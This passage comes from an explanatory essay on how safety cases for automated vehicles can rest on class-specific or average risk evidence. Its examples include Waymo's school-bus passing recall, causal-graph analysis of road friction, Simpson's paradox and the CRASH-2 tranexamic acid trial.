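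Waymo explained the cause in a filing published by NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the system predicted the behavior of other road users. After that, the system sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and the company installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

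The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, one of them while a student was still in the road. According to The Robot Report, five took place after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when students usually travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

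On the clear morning of 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus on a dry road in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a different sequence of events. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

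On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query is still open, and its existence does not mean that NHTSA has found the remedy inadequate.

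None of the 12 cited violations led to a crash, so they did not affect the crash rates that make Waymo's average look so good. They were also rare per mile. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles between the first and last citations, or more than a million miles per citation. But children are at risk only where the car meets a stopped bus, so violations per encounter is a more useful measure. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency could calculate the rate from that number and a count of violations, but the public cannot because, as Bot Mutiny notes, the agency's summary marks the total number of incidents as confidential.

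The case supports both sides. The fault came from a rule that is sensible in general, since a car that gets out of the way of buses usually helps traffic. The rule failed in one class of situation, where the law requires the car to stay put. However, Waymo found the fault by monitoring its whole fleet, and evidence about the class alone would not have shown the company what to repair. Correcting the software's prediction could not stop a remote assistant from giving the wrong answer.

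Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The five drivers in Austin suggest that illegal passing is not unusual. Someone who judges by net risk could conclude that the cars were no worse than the rest of the traffic. Koopman and Widen's standard leads to the opposite conclusion, because a human driver who does the same thing commits an offence.

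### Whether the list of classes can be complete

Some dangers on American roads, such as a stopped school bus, are easy to list. Others are harder to foresee, so defenders of average risk reduction object that no list of dangers is complete. Neurohr and colleagues reply by assuming that traffic has a limited, manageable number of relevant factors and that these factors leave traces in a growing body of data. If both assumptions are true, new data should reveal fewer and fewer new factors until the list is practically complete, a point known as saturation.

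They call their evidence for the assumptions "non-conclusive" and restrict it to automated passenger cars that drive in German cities and use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. One piece of evidence is that their catalogue contains 166 candidates, a manageable number. Another is that in a tally of about 13,000 urban accidents, only 94, or 0.7%, involved none of the listed factors, and the median accident involved six.

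The low figure of 0.7% offers limited reassurance because the list includes factors as broad as "intersection" and "speed", so an accident at a crossroads counts as covered even if its real cause is missing from the list. The 50 candidates that Babisch and colleagues did not find may have played no part in these accidents, or GIDAS may not record them, which raises a doubt about the assumption that factors leave traces. Saturation, the point at which human accident reports stop yielding new factors, would likewise show only that engineers had exhausted those reports. A new sensor or software release could still introduce a danger that no human driver has faced.

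Many rare dangers together can matter as much as a common one. If a thousand unlisted dangers each caused one death per 700 billion kilometres, their combined death rate would equal that of German motorways. A test fleet might drive for years without encountering most of them.

Even a complete list of factors would not cover every situation, because factors can occur together. A car that passes a separate test for each factor may still fail when several occur at once. The 116 factors in the accident data form 6,670 pairs and 253,460 groups of three, and some combinations are common. In four out of five accidents with an obstructed view, the road users' planned paths also crossed. When another road user also ignored the right of way, the share of accidents with serious injury or death rose from 17% to 21%.

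Engineers can make a list more complete by defining its classes more broadly. "Any conflict with another road user" covers many dangers, but a test result for it is little more than another average. "A stopped school bus when the software predicts that the bus will move" is narrow enough to guide a repair, but hardly anyone would have listed it before September 2025. The assumption of a manageable list is therefore most plausible for broad classes, for which test evidence is least informative. The German project's list is a sound basis for a developer's claim to have examined the known dangers of city traffic. To claim that no others remain, the developer would need evidence that neither assumption yet provides, and would have to keep looking for new classes after the cars are on the road.

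## The case for causal evidence

A developer who has identified slippery roads as a hazard can record thousands of drives on them and still misjudge the danger. Drivers slow down on ice, so the recordings mix the effect of the ice with the effect of the drivers' caution. Causal methods are meant to separate these effects and then establish whether a safety principle reduces the danger of the ice itself.

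### Why snow can look safe

Simple comparisons of American crash records can be misleading. HealthDay's *First Snowfall Most Perilous for Drivers* describes a study in which fatal crashes were 7% less likely on snowy days than in good weather, although non-fatal crashes were more common. Eisenberg, one of the researchers, said that people drive much more slowly in snow, which makes their crashes less severe, and that fewer people are on the road. Snow looks far more dangerous when crashes are counted per kilometre driven. *Risk of death in crashes on Ontario's highways* cites a comparison of American interstate highways that found 5.86 crashes per million vehicle-kilometres during snowstorms and 0.41 in clear weather, a fourteenfold difference.

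Drivers' caution also distorts criticality metrics. Average speeds on snow are 15 to 30% lower than on dry roads, according to *Parameter calibration method for car-following models under snowy weather conditions*. Drivers on snow also leave 40 to 60% more time between themselves and the car in front, according to *A hybrid car-following behavior prediction framework for snowy weather*.

In the earlier example, a car on packed snow had a brake threat number (BTN) of 1.27 when travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres behind another doing 10 m/s. Suppose both cars travel 25% more slowly, at 15 and 7.5 m/s, and the one behind leaves a gap of 1.5 seconds instead of one. The gap is then 22.5 metres and the required braking is 7.5² / 45 = 1.25 m/s², so the recorded criticality halves to a BTN of 0.64, even though the snow is just as slippery.

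Drivers' caution weakens the association between a danger and criticality, so a developer who screens possible dangers by that association might drop a factor that is dangerous to any car that fails to slow down, as an ADS might. Yasanthi, Mehran and Alhajyaseen (2021), in *Modelling speed behaviour in rural highways*, measured speeds on a highway in Alberta, Canada. Mean speeds were clearly lower when light snow was falling and a sensor warned of ice, which suggested to them that drivers respond more to hazards they can perceive. An ADS that does not detect the ice will not slow down, and records of cautious human drivers provide little evidence of what happens next.

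### Causal graphs and interventions

To isolate the effect of ice, an analyst has to compare the same driving with and without it. Koopmann and colleagues do this with the theory of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who combined probability with diagrams called causal graphs. Each node in a graph is a variable, and an arrow from A to B means that A may directly influence B. The arrows must not form a loop. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out a direct influence.

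A simple graph for the snow example has two paths:

- snow on the road → low friction → BTN
- snow on the road → speed → BTN

Snow makes the road slippery, and drivers who see it slow down. Snow is therefore a confounder, a common cause of friction and BTN that makes their association differ from the causal effect of friction on BTN.

Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets the variable X to the value x. In the graph, the analyst deletes every arrow into X, fixes its value and leaves everything else unchanged. Under do(low friction), the road becomes slippery with no more snow than usual for drivers to see, so they keep to their usual speeds. Observing low friction instead selects the drives in which the road was slippery, and most of those are slow.

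The analyst can often calculate the result of an intervention from ordinary recordings. This requires a set of measured variables, S, that meets two conditions known as the back-door criterion:

- No variable in S is a direct or indirect effect of X.
- S blocks every path between X and the outcome that starts with an arrow into X.

For a criticality metric φ, the back-door adjustment formula is then

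E(φ | do(X = x)) = Σ_s E(φ | X = x, S = s) P(S = s)

The formula weights each speed by how common it is in all driving, whereas an ordinary average over slippery drives would weight it by how common it is on slippery roads.

In the simple graph, speed alone meets both conditions. Suppose a developer has recorded 10,000 drives, with these invented results:

| Road | Slow drives | Mean highest BTN | Fast drives | Mean highest BTN |
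|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery | 900 | 0.24 | 100 | 0.72 |
| Good grip | 1,800 | 0.12 | 7,200 | 0.36 |

The ordinary averages are 0.288 on slippery roads and 0.312 on roads with good grip, so slippery roads look slightly safer. Yet at either speed, the BTN is twice as high on slippery roads. Slow drives make up 27% of the total and fast drives 73%, so the adjusted values are

E(φ | do(low friction)) = 0.27 × 0.24 + 0.73 × 0.72 = 0.590

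E(φ | do(good grip)) = 0.27 × 0.12 + 0.73 × 0.36 = 0.295

Low friction doubles the mean BTN, as expected if it halves the available braking. But the estimate depends heavily on the 100 fast drives on slippery roads, which receive 73% of the weight. If every driver had slowed down on slippery roads, there would be no such drives and the analyst could not apply the formula.

The calculation also depends on the graph being right. Some drivers slow down because they feel the tyres slip, not because they see snow. For them, low friction causes the change in speed, so adjusting for speed would remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

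Adjusting for the wrong variable can even create a false association. Neurohr (2023), in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, gives an abstract graph with five variables, which could have the following meanings:

- Air temperature (V₁) and the amount of traffic (V₂) both influence how much snow lies on the road (V₃), because ploughs clear busy roads first.
- Temperature and snow influence friction (X).
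- Traffic, snow and friction influence the BTN (Y).

These arrows split the joint probability of all five variables into factors:

P(v₁, v₂, v₃, x, y) = P(v₁) P(v₂) P(v₃ | v₁, v₂) P(x | v₁, v₃) P(y | v₂, v₃, x)

The intervention do(X = x) removes the factor P(x | v₁, v₃) and leaves the others alone.

Comparing roads with equal amounts of snow would attribute to ice some of the hard braking that traffic causes. If a busy road is still covered despite the ploughs, the weather is probably very cold. Among snow-covered roads, the busy ones therefore tend to be colder and more slippery, and they also have more hard braking because of the traffic. Statisticians call snow a collider here because temperature and traffic both affect it. The analyst can solve the problem by adjusting for temperature, traffic, or both, as well as snow.

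### From a graph to a safety principle

Koopmann and colleagues define a causal relation as a causal graph together with a context. The graph must contain a variable X with two values, one for the class of danger (cp) and one for its absence (¬cp). It must also contain a criticality metric with no outgoing arrows. The context is a set of statements about the scenarios the graph covers.

For low friction, the context is a road with a bend or a junction, in any weather, with no roadworks and no other vehicle that affects what the car does. This context covers the car alone on the snowy bend, but not the car closing on another. Two drivers react to each other, which tends to create a loop in the graph, and modelling them would require separate nodes for successive moments. A stricter context simplifies the graph but covers less driving.

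The method asks four questions about a causal relation:

- **Q1:** Do the causes in the graph explain how the class of danger arises?
- **Q2:** How large is the causal effect of the class on the metric?
- **Q3:** How much of the measured criticality does the class explain?
- **Q4:** How far does a safety principle reduce the measured criticality?

Engineers answer them in the course of eleven steps:

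1. Define the class so that it is measurable, such as μ ≤ 0.4, and set the context.
2. Check that the class goes together with higher criticality or that experts consider it relevant anyway. If neither is true, stop.
3. Check whether an existing causal relation already explains the class (Q1). If so, stop.
4. Draw a graph of how the class arises and how it affects the metric.
5. Test whether the graph explains how the class arises (Q1). If not, revise the graph.
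6. Test whether the class explains enough of the measured criticality (Q3). If not, revise the graph.
7. Estimate the causal effect of the class on the metric (Q2). If it is too small, stop.
8. Estimate how strongly the variables before and after the class in the graph act, and how far designers can control them (Q2).
9. Choose variables that are both influential and controllable.
10. Turn them into safety principles, such as weather limits on the service.
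11. Test whether each principle sufficiently reduces the causal effect of the class on measured criticality (Q4). If not, return to step 9.

Without the option of relying on experts in step 2, the method would discard slippery roads in the invented example, where they look safer than other roads.

Two formulas answer Q2. The average causal effect (ACE) is a difference and the relative causal effect (RCE) a ratio:

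ACE = E(φ | do(X = cp)) − E(φ | do(X = ¬cp))

RCE = E(φ | do(X = cp)) / E(φ | do(X = ¬cp))

In the invented example, the ACE is 0.590 − 0.295 = 0.295 and the RCE is 2. For Q3, Koopmann and colleagues define the extent of explanation,

σ = 1 − E(φ | do(X = ¬cp)) / E(φ)

where E(φ) is the ordinary mean over all recorded drives. It is 0.310 in the example, so σ is about 5%. If every road had good grip and speeds stayed the same, the mean BTN would fall by only a twentieth. Low friction has a strong effect, but it occurs in only a tenth of the drives, and most of those are slow.

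Q1 is harder to reduce to a formula, because a model can get the frequency of a danger right and its causes wrong. The paper illustrates this with two small models of heavy rain, one representing reality and the other giving the rain the correct frequency but different causes. Comparing frequencies shows no difference between the models, but two scores that also compare how the variables depend on each other are slightly above zero, at 0.014 and 0.018. Koopmann and colleagues set no pass mark for these scores, which they intend as guidance for experts.

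Koopmann also worked on *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025), which compares the ACE and RCE with the measures engineers use to rank component failures in fault trees. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), by a separate group, uses the ACE to estimate, for example, how a vehicle on the left affects the chance of a collision. Engineers often do not know the true graph of a system, so the method infers one from recorded data instead of relying on experts to draw it. This still requires judgement, because two graphs can fit the same recordings equally well and predict different results for an intervention.

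### The friction model

The friction graph has about fifty variables. They cover the weather, the road surface, the tyres, the car's planned movements and the physics of braking and cornering. Measuring all of them on every drive would be impractical, so Koopmann and colleagues used software to search the graph for a smaller set that meets the back-door criterion. It found nine variables:

| Adjustment variable | Where the data come from |
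|---|---|
| Forward speed | Satellite positioning |
| Planned acceleration | The car's planning software |
| Planned steering | The car's planning software |
| Wheel slip (how far the wheels' rolling speed differs from the car's speed) | Electronic stability control |
| Slip angle (between where a tyre points and where it moves) | Electronic stability control |
| Tyre temperature | Sensor in the car |
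| Tyre pressure | Sensor in the car |
| Tyre type | Markings on the tyre |
| Tyre's wet-grip rating | Markings on the tyre |

The list contains no weather or road variables. If the graph is right, snow and rain can affect the metric only through friction or one of these nine variables, so adjusting for the nine also removes the confounding by weather. The list also omits the required braking and steering, because they are components of the metric.

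Nine variables still require a lot of data. Dividing each into only three levels gives 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, and the data should include drives with and without low friction for each combination that occurs in practice. As Neurohr points out, the car must also detect during the drive that it is in the right context, so that it records at the right times.

A test team can fill gaps in the recordings by seeking out icy roads. Koopmann and colleagues say that the recordings need not contain each combination exactly as often as real traffic does. That is true of the comparisons within each combination, but the weights P(S = s) must still match the driving that the safety case covers. Otherwise, a winter test programme would produce the ACE for its own mix of conditions. The 2022 paper lists the variables but leaves the size of the effect to later work.

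### Two ways to address a class

Rules that make a class of danger less frequent and rules that reduce its effect act at different places in the graph. To make the danger less frequent, Neurohr and colleagues suggest intervening on its causes, for example by excluding certain weather from the ODD or rerouting the car. To reduce its effect, engineers intervene between the danger and the metric, for example by having the car change its planned path when a child is playing near the lane.

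The weather rule from Koopmann and colleagues (no driving in frost when precipitation reaches 10 mm an hour) limits how often vehicles drive in dangerous conditions. Data from Alberta suggest that it would achieve little there. Over 15 months, Yasanthi and colleagues recorded 1.55 million passing vehicles, about 270,000 of them while the sensor was warning of ice. Most of those passed when nothing was falling. Only about 3,400 vehicles passed in snow or other frozen precipitation of even 2 mm an hour, a fifth of the rule's threshold. A rule based on ice warnings would address the danger more directly, but it would also stop the service much more often.

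A safety case has to state which of the two improvements it claims. Let R = 1 mean that the car follows the rule and R = 0 that it does not. The reduction in frequency is

P(X = cp | do(R = 0)) − P(X = cp | do(R = 1))

and the class-specific reduction in criticality is

Δ = E(φ | do(X = cp), do(R = 0)) − E(φ | do(X = cp), do(R = 1))

If Δ is positive, the rule mitigates the class. A rule that only keeps the car off slippery roads has a Δ of zero, because do(X = cp) puts the car on a slippery road whether or not it follows the rule. Such a rule can be valuable, but it would fail step 11 of the procedure if engineers applied the wording literally. Koopmann and colleagues accept a reduction in either frequency or effect when they discuss the weather rule.

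The formula for Δ also applies to rules that were not written for a particular class. Neurohr and colleagues include "reduce speed" and "keep sufficient distance to front" among the principles that reduce an effect, and note that such rules are largely independent of any one class. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier objections to the 5-metre rule, which also concerns distance.

Koopmann and colleagues point out that the positive risk balance is itself a causal requirement, because it requires that introducing an ADS result in less harm than not introducing it.

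### How a smaller ACE can mislead

The ACE seems a natural way to test a safety principle. If low friction raises the BTN by less when the car follows the rule, the rule appears to have mitigated low friction. But the ACE is a difference between slippery roads and other roads, so it also shrinks when driving on the other roads becomes more dangerous. These invented figures compare three changes to the same car:

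| Version of the car | Mean BTN under do(low friction) | Mean BTN under do(good grip) | ACE | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | – |
| Follows more closely on roads with good grip | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Slows down on slippery roads | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Drives more carefully everywhere | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

Following more closely on good roads lowers the ACE from 0.60 to 0.45 and the RCE from 4 to 2.3. Driving on slippery roads is no safer, with the mean still at 0.80, and driving elsewhere has become more dangerous. An engineer who applied step 11 by comparing the two ACEs could accept this change as a safety principle for slippery roads.

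Comparing ACEs can also lead an engineer to make the opposite mistake and reject a change that improves safety. A car that drives more carefully everywhere is safer on slippery roads, but its ACE rises to 0.65 because it improves even more on other roads. Δ avoids both mistakes because it compares slippery roads only with slippery roads. The ACE remains useful in step 7, where engineers decide whether a danger matters enough to need a principle.

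### Why randomised trials are rarely possible

Medical researchers usually avoid confounding by assigning treatments at random, so that no other cause can influence both the treatment and the outcome. Random assignment physically carries out the intervention that do(X = x) represents in a causal graph, and researchers can estimate the effect without knowing the graph.

Koopmann and colleagues see several obstacles to running trials on public roads. Researchers cannot justify creating black ice on a street to study crashes. A trial is ethical, in their view, only if the researchers are reasonably certain that it will lower criticality or leave it unchanged. Obtaining informed consent from everyone the cars might meet is almost impossible. Each trial also tests only one causal link, so a graph with dozens of links would require many trials.

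These objections are strongest against trials that impose a danger. A trial of a safety principle is easier to defend, although other road users would still not have consented to it. For example, an operator could install a new rule for icy roads on a randomly chosen half of its cars. If the rule does not change which icy roads the cars drive on, comparing the two groups on those roads estimates Δ. The same comparison would not estimate Δ for the weather rule, because cars that stay in the depot during sleet encounter different icy conditions from cars that do not.

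An experimenter can make the road as slippery as necessary on a test track or in a simulator. The results apply to real traffic only if the artificial setting responds to interventions in the same way as real traffic. Neither setting does so automatically, and Neurohr warns in the slides that "real knowledge can not be gained from a simulation". Koopmann and colleagues are less strict. They want engineers to build and check the graph with real data first, but they then allow simulation for testing safety principles once engineers have validated the simulator for the context.

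They also suggest a way to detect an invalid simulator. Several sets of adjustment variables may meet the back-door criterion, and each should give the same causal effect. In the graph with snow, temperature and traffic, an analyst could adjust once for snow and temperature and once for snow and traffic. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the simulator or the graph is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both calculations could share an error.

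### The average inside a causal estimate

Causal estimates have the same problem that led Koopmann and colleagues to distrust averages. In the example with 10,000 drives, low friction raised the mean BTN by 0.12 in slow drives and by 0.36 in fast ones. The ACE of 0.295 is the weighted mean of these two effects, so it overstates the effect in slow drives and understates it in fast ones. If the same car operated in a city with lower speeds, its ACE would be smaller even if the ice were just as slippery.

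The class-specific reduction Δ is also an average. Suppose half of the slippery roads in a context have wet leaves and the other half have black ice. A new rule makes the car slow down when its camera detects a slippery surface and lets it drive a little faster otherwise. The camera detects wet leaves but not black ice. The mean BTN falls from 0.70 to 0.30 on leaves and rises from 0.90 to 1.00 on black ice. Over the whole class, it falls from 0.80 to 0.65, so Δ is 0.15 and the developer could claim to have mitigated slippery roads, even though the rule has made the car more dangerous on black ice.

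A different metric can help. If φ is 1 when the BTN reaches 1 during a drive and 0 otherwise, its mean is the probability that the car reaches a situation where braking alone cannot prevent a collision. A rule that improves many mild situations and worsens a few severe ones would then no longer look beneficial. But this probability is still an average over leaves and black ice.

The developer can also narrow the context and estimate Δ for black ice alone. Each narrower context requires its own check of the graph and has fewer drives to support the estimate. It could be divided again by speed or type of bend, but the developer has to stop at some point. The safety case should then state which mix of surfaces, speeds and road layouts the claim about slippery roads covers.

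## What an average reduction implies about one class

An average over mixed conditions, whether all driving or only slippery roads, is a weighted sum of the averages for its parts. A developer can use that sum to work out how much the overall average implies about any one part, which is usually nothing for a small class such as slippery roads.

### How much each class counts

Divide all driving into classes that do not overlap. If class k makes up a share p_k of the driving and has a mean brake threat number (BTN) of m_k, the overall mean is

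M = Σ p_k m_k

If a rule changes the class means but not the shares, the overall mean changes by

ΔM = Σ p_k Δm_k

Suppose an ADS does 95% of its driving on dry roads, with a mean BTN of 0.20, and 5% on slippery roads, with a mean of 0.80. The overall mean is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.23. Three invented rules then have these effects:

| Rule | Dry roads | Slippery roads | Overall mean | Fall in overall mean |
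|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.2300 | – |
| A: helps on dry roads only | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.1825 | 20.7% |
| B: helps on dry roads, harms on slippery ones | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.1875 | 18.5% |
| C: halves the BTN on slippery roads only | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.2100 | 8.7% |

Rules A and B look almost equally good in the last column, although B makes slippery roads more dangerous. Rule C looks worst, but it is the only one a safety case could cite as a mitigation for slippery roads. Under rule B, the mean for slippery roads could rise to 1.75, well above the limit of 1 for braking, before the increase cancelled the gain on dry roads.

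Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the driver fails to, is a similar case. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reported that cars whose systems could detect pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without them. There was no difference at night on roads without streetlights, so a manufacturer would have been wrong to cite the 27% as evidence about those roads.

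The evidence is less clear for automated vehicles. Jang cites a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), who matched 2,100 accidents involving vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance against 35,113 involving human drivers. The automated vehicles did better in most situations, but they had accidents 5.25 times as often at dawn or dusk and about twice as often in turns. The study mixes driverless cars with cars that a human supervises, so its result for turns is not directly comparable with Jang's.

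If the shares stay fixed, a fall in the overall mean proves that at least one class improved, because the sum cannot fall unless one of its terms does. It does not show which class improved.

### An upper limit on the danger in one class

Koopmann and colleagues require a criticality metric to be zero or greater. No class can then contribute more than the total, so p_k m_k ≤ M and

m_k ≤ M / p_k

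With rule B in force, the overall mean BTN is 0.1875 and slippery roads make up 5% of the driving. The mean BTN on slippery roads is therefore at most 0.1875 / 0.05 = 3.75. This bound is too high to show that the mean on slippery roads stays within the braking limit of 1. To bring the bound below 1, the developer would need an overall mean below 0.05, or a service that does more than 18.75% of its driving on slippery roads.

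A measurement on dry roads makes the limit much tighter. If the developer knows that their mean is 0.15, the mean on slippery roads must be

(0.1875 − 0.95 × 0.15) / 0.05 = 0.90

But this calculation magnifies errors. If the true mean on dry roads were 0.16 instead of 0.15, the answer would be 0.71, and the developer would conclude that rule B had made slippery roads safer. Measuring directly on slippery roads is usually better.

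### Changes in the mix of driving

So far the shares have stayed the same. If they change too, the change in the overall mean has two parts:

ΔM = Σ p_k Δm_k + Σ m′_k Δp_k

Here m′_k is the class mean after the change. The first sum measures how much safer or more dangerous each class has become, and the second measures the effect of the new mix.

Suppose slippery roads fall from 20% of driving to 5%, while the mean BTN stays at 0.80 on slippery roads and 0.20 on dry ones. The overall mean falls 28%, from 0.32 to 0.23, although the car drives as before on each surface. A developer who installed a new rule at the end of February and compared February with April could see this reduction from the thaw alone.

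The average can even fall when every class gets worse. If the mean in the same example rises by 10% on both surfaces, to 0.88 and 0.22, the overall mean still falls from 0.32 to 0.25. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described a related case in 1951. In his example, a treatment raised the recovery rate from 57% to 61% among men and from 40% to 44% among women. Yet overall, half of the patients recovered in both the treated and untreated groups. Most of the treated patients were women, who recovered less often than men with or without treatment.

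Such reversals also occur in real data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes early Covid-19 figures in which a larger share of known cases died in Italy than in China, although the share was higher in China within every age group. It also cites simulations that put the probability of a reversal in a randomly generated table at no more than 3%. But fleet data are not random in this way, because weather, routes and traffic can change between measurement periods.

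Pearl (2013) states a theorem in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that rules out a reversal if an action does not change the sizes of the subgroups. Under that condition, an action that makes an event more likely in every subgroup also makes it more likely overall. Simulating the same drives with and without a rule meets the condition as long as the rule does not change the route, but comparing two periods on public roads may not.

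Whether to correct for a change in the mix depends on its cause. If the weather caused it, the developer should remove its effect by applying the same shares to both periods. If the rule keeps the car off icy roads, as limits on the operational design domain (ODD) do, the new mix is part of the rule's benefit, and the correction would leave that benefit out of the estimate. The records may look identical in both cases, so the developer needs to know what caused the change.

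### A lower mean with more extreme cases

Dividing driving into classes does not help if the mean is the wrong summary of each class. Take 100 situations on the same kind of road, all with a BTN of 0.5. After a software change, 95 of them have a BTN of 0.35 and five have a BTN of 1.2. The mean falls from 0.5 to 0.3925, or by 21.5%, but the car can no longer brake in time in five situations where it previously could.

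A rule that increases the gap to the car in front might have this effect if it led to a few dangerous cut-ins.

The mean limits how many situations can be extreme. Each situation with a BTN of at least 1 adds at least 1 to the total, so if the mean over 100 situations is 0.39, at most 39 of them can have a BTN that high. This limit is weak, so a developer should also report the actual count, which requires no more data than the mean.

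### A drug that helped early and may have harmed late

An average most often misleads about a class because the same measure has different effects in different conditions, as rule B does, rather than because of a change in the mix or an extreme case. Medical researchers call this heterogeneity of treatment effects. It can occur even in a large randomised trial, and balancing the groups does not remove it. It differs from Simpson's paradox, in which every subgroup contradicts the overall result.

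The CRASH-2 trial tested tranexamic acid, a drug that slows the breakdown of blood clots, on 20,211 injured adults in 274 hospitals. Doctors gave each patient either the drug or a placebo, randomly assigned, within eight hours of the injury. According to *Prehospital tranexamic acid for trauma victims*, 4.9% of the patients who received the drug bled to death, compared with 5.7% of those who received the placebo. That is a relative risk of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.96).

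Roberts, Shakur and colleagues (2011), in *The importance of early treatment with tranexamic acid in bleeding trauma patients*, then divided the patients by how soon treatment began:

| Time from injury to treatment | Deaths from bleeding, drug | Deaths from bleeding, placebo | Relative risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 198 of 3,747 (5.3%) | 286 of 3,704 (7.7%) | 0.68 | 0.57–0.82 |
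| 1 to 3 hours | 147 of 3,037 (4.8%) | 184 of 2,996 (6.1%) | 0.79 | 0.64–0.97 |
| More than 3 hours | 144 of 3,272 (4.4%) | 103 of 3,362 (3.1%) | 1.44 | 1.12–1.84 |

The formula for fixed shares reproduces the overall result. The three groups made up 37%, 30% and 33% of the patients, and their death rates changed by −2.4, −1.3 and +1.3 percentage points, which gives a weighted sum of about −0.85 points. If 59% of the patients, instead of 33%, had received treatment after three hours, and the effect in each group had been the same, the average benefit would have disappeared. The overall figure therefore applies to this trial's mix of early and late patients, just as the average for a design rule applies to one mix of roads.

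The researchers had not expected late treatment to do harm, and in 2011 they wrote only that it "could be harmful". *Tranexamic acid in bleeding trauma patients* (Roberts, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports a later analysis of whether patients treated late differed in some other way that explained the result. More of them had head injuries, for example, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded patients with head injuries. They suggest a biological explanation. Soon after an injury, the body may break down clots too quickly, and the drug prevents this. About three hours later, the body has largely stopped breaking them down, and slowing the process further may make a different clotting disorder worse.

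Even the figures for each group do not show what fraction of patients the drug harmed. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) defines this fraction as the probability that a treatment worsens a person's outcome, and notes that a subgroup average still compares two means. *What's the Harm?* (2022) explains that researchers can only put limits on the fraction, even with experimental data. Each patient receives either the drug or the placebo, so nobody can observe both outcomes.

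In CRASH-2, the overall death rates imply that the drug killed between zero and 4.9% of patients. Zero is possible because fewer patients died with the drug than without it. But among patients treated late, the death rate was 1.3 points higher with the drug. If none of that difference was due to chance, the drug killed at least 1.3% of them, or about 0.4% of all patients.

Developers of automated vehicles have an advantage over the doctors because a simulator can run the same drive with and without a rule. As before, D_i is the amount by which the rule lowers the highest BTN in drive i. The developer can count the drives with a negative D_i, where the rule raised the highest BTN, and look at what they have in common. If most are on black ice, the developer has found a class that was not visible in the average. On public roads each drive happens only once, so a fleet operator, like the doctors,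 cannot observe both outcomes.

### When an average supports a claim about a class

An average risk reduction can support a claim about one class under certain conditions. The examples so far support the view of Koopmann and colleagues that an untargeted rule justifies only a claim about the average, but that view is too strong as a general rule.

**The class accounts for most of the danger.** Before the rule, class k contributed p_k m_k to the overall mean. If the new overall mean is smaller than that contribution, the class must have improved, provided that its share of the driving has not changed. Put another way, if the class accounted for a fraction c of the original total, any overall reduction greater than 1 − c proves an improvement within it. The same test works for crashes:

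| Class | Share of the original total | Overall reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dry roads, invented example | 83% | More than 17% |
| Collisions between vehicles at intersections, Waymo's human benchmark | 40% | More than 60% |
| Low friction, German urban injury accidents | 25% | More than 75% |
| Slippery roads, invented example | 17% | More than 83% |

The 18.5% fall under rule B is therefore enough to prove an improvement on dry roads, but it proves nothing about slippery ones.

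Waymo's overall reduction is large enough to show that some types of crash fell. Its injury crashes are 82% below the benchmark, so collisions at intersections must have fallen, even without a separate count. The total narrowly fails to show the same for front-to-rear crashes, in which the front of one vehicle hits the rear of another. The benchmark implies 169 of these, and Waymo had about 180 injury crashes in all. If all 180 had been front-to-rear, Waymo would have had more of them than human drivers did. Only the breakdown by type shows that there were 88.

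A large enough average reduction can imply that a car is safer on slippery roads, even if none of its rules targets them. In the German accident data, low friction was present in 203 of 826 injury accidents per billion kilometres. Suppose an ADS drove on the same mix of roads and had 82% fewer injury accidents, which would leave 149 per billion kilometres. Even if all of these involved low friction, accidents with low friction would have fallen by at least 27%. No ADS has such a record in German cities.

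If the reduction is too small for this test, the developer can still combine it with the mix of crashes. Let R be the overall crash rate of the automated cars divided by that of human drivers, and S_k the share of type k among the automated cars' crashes divided by its share among human ones. The ratio of the two crash rates for that type is then

R_k = R × S_k

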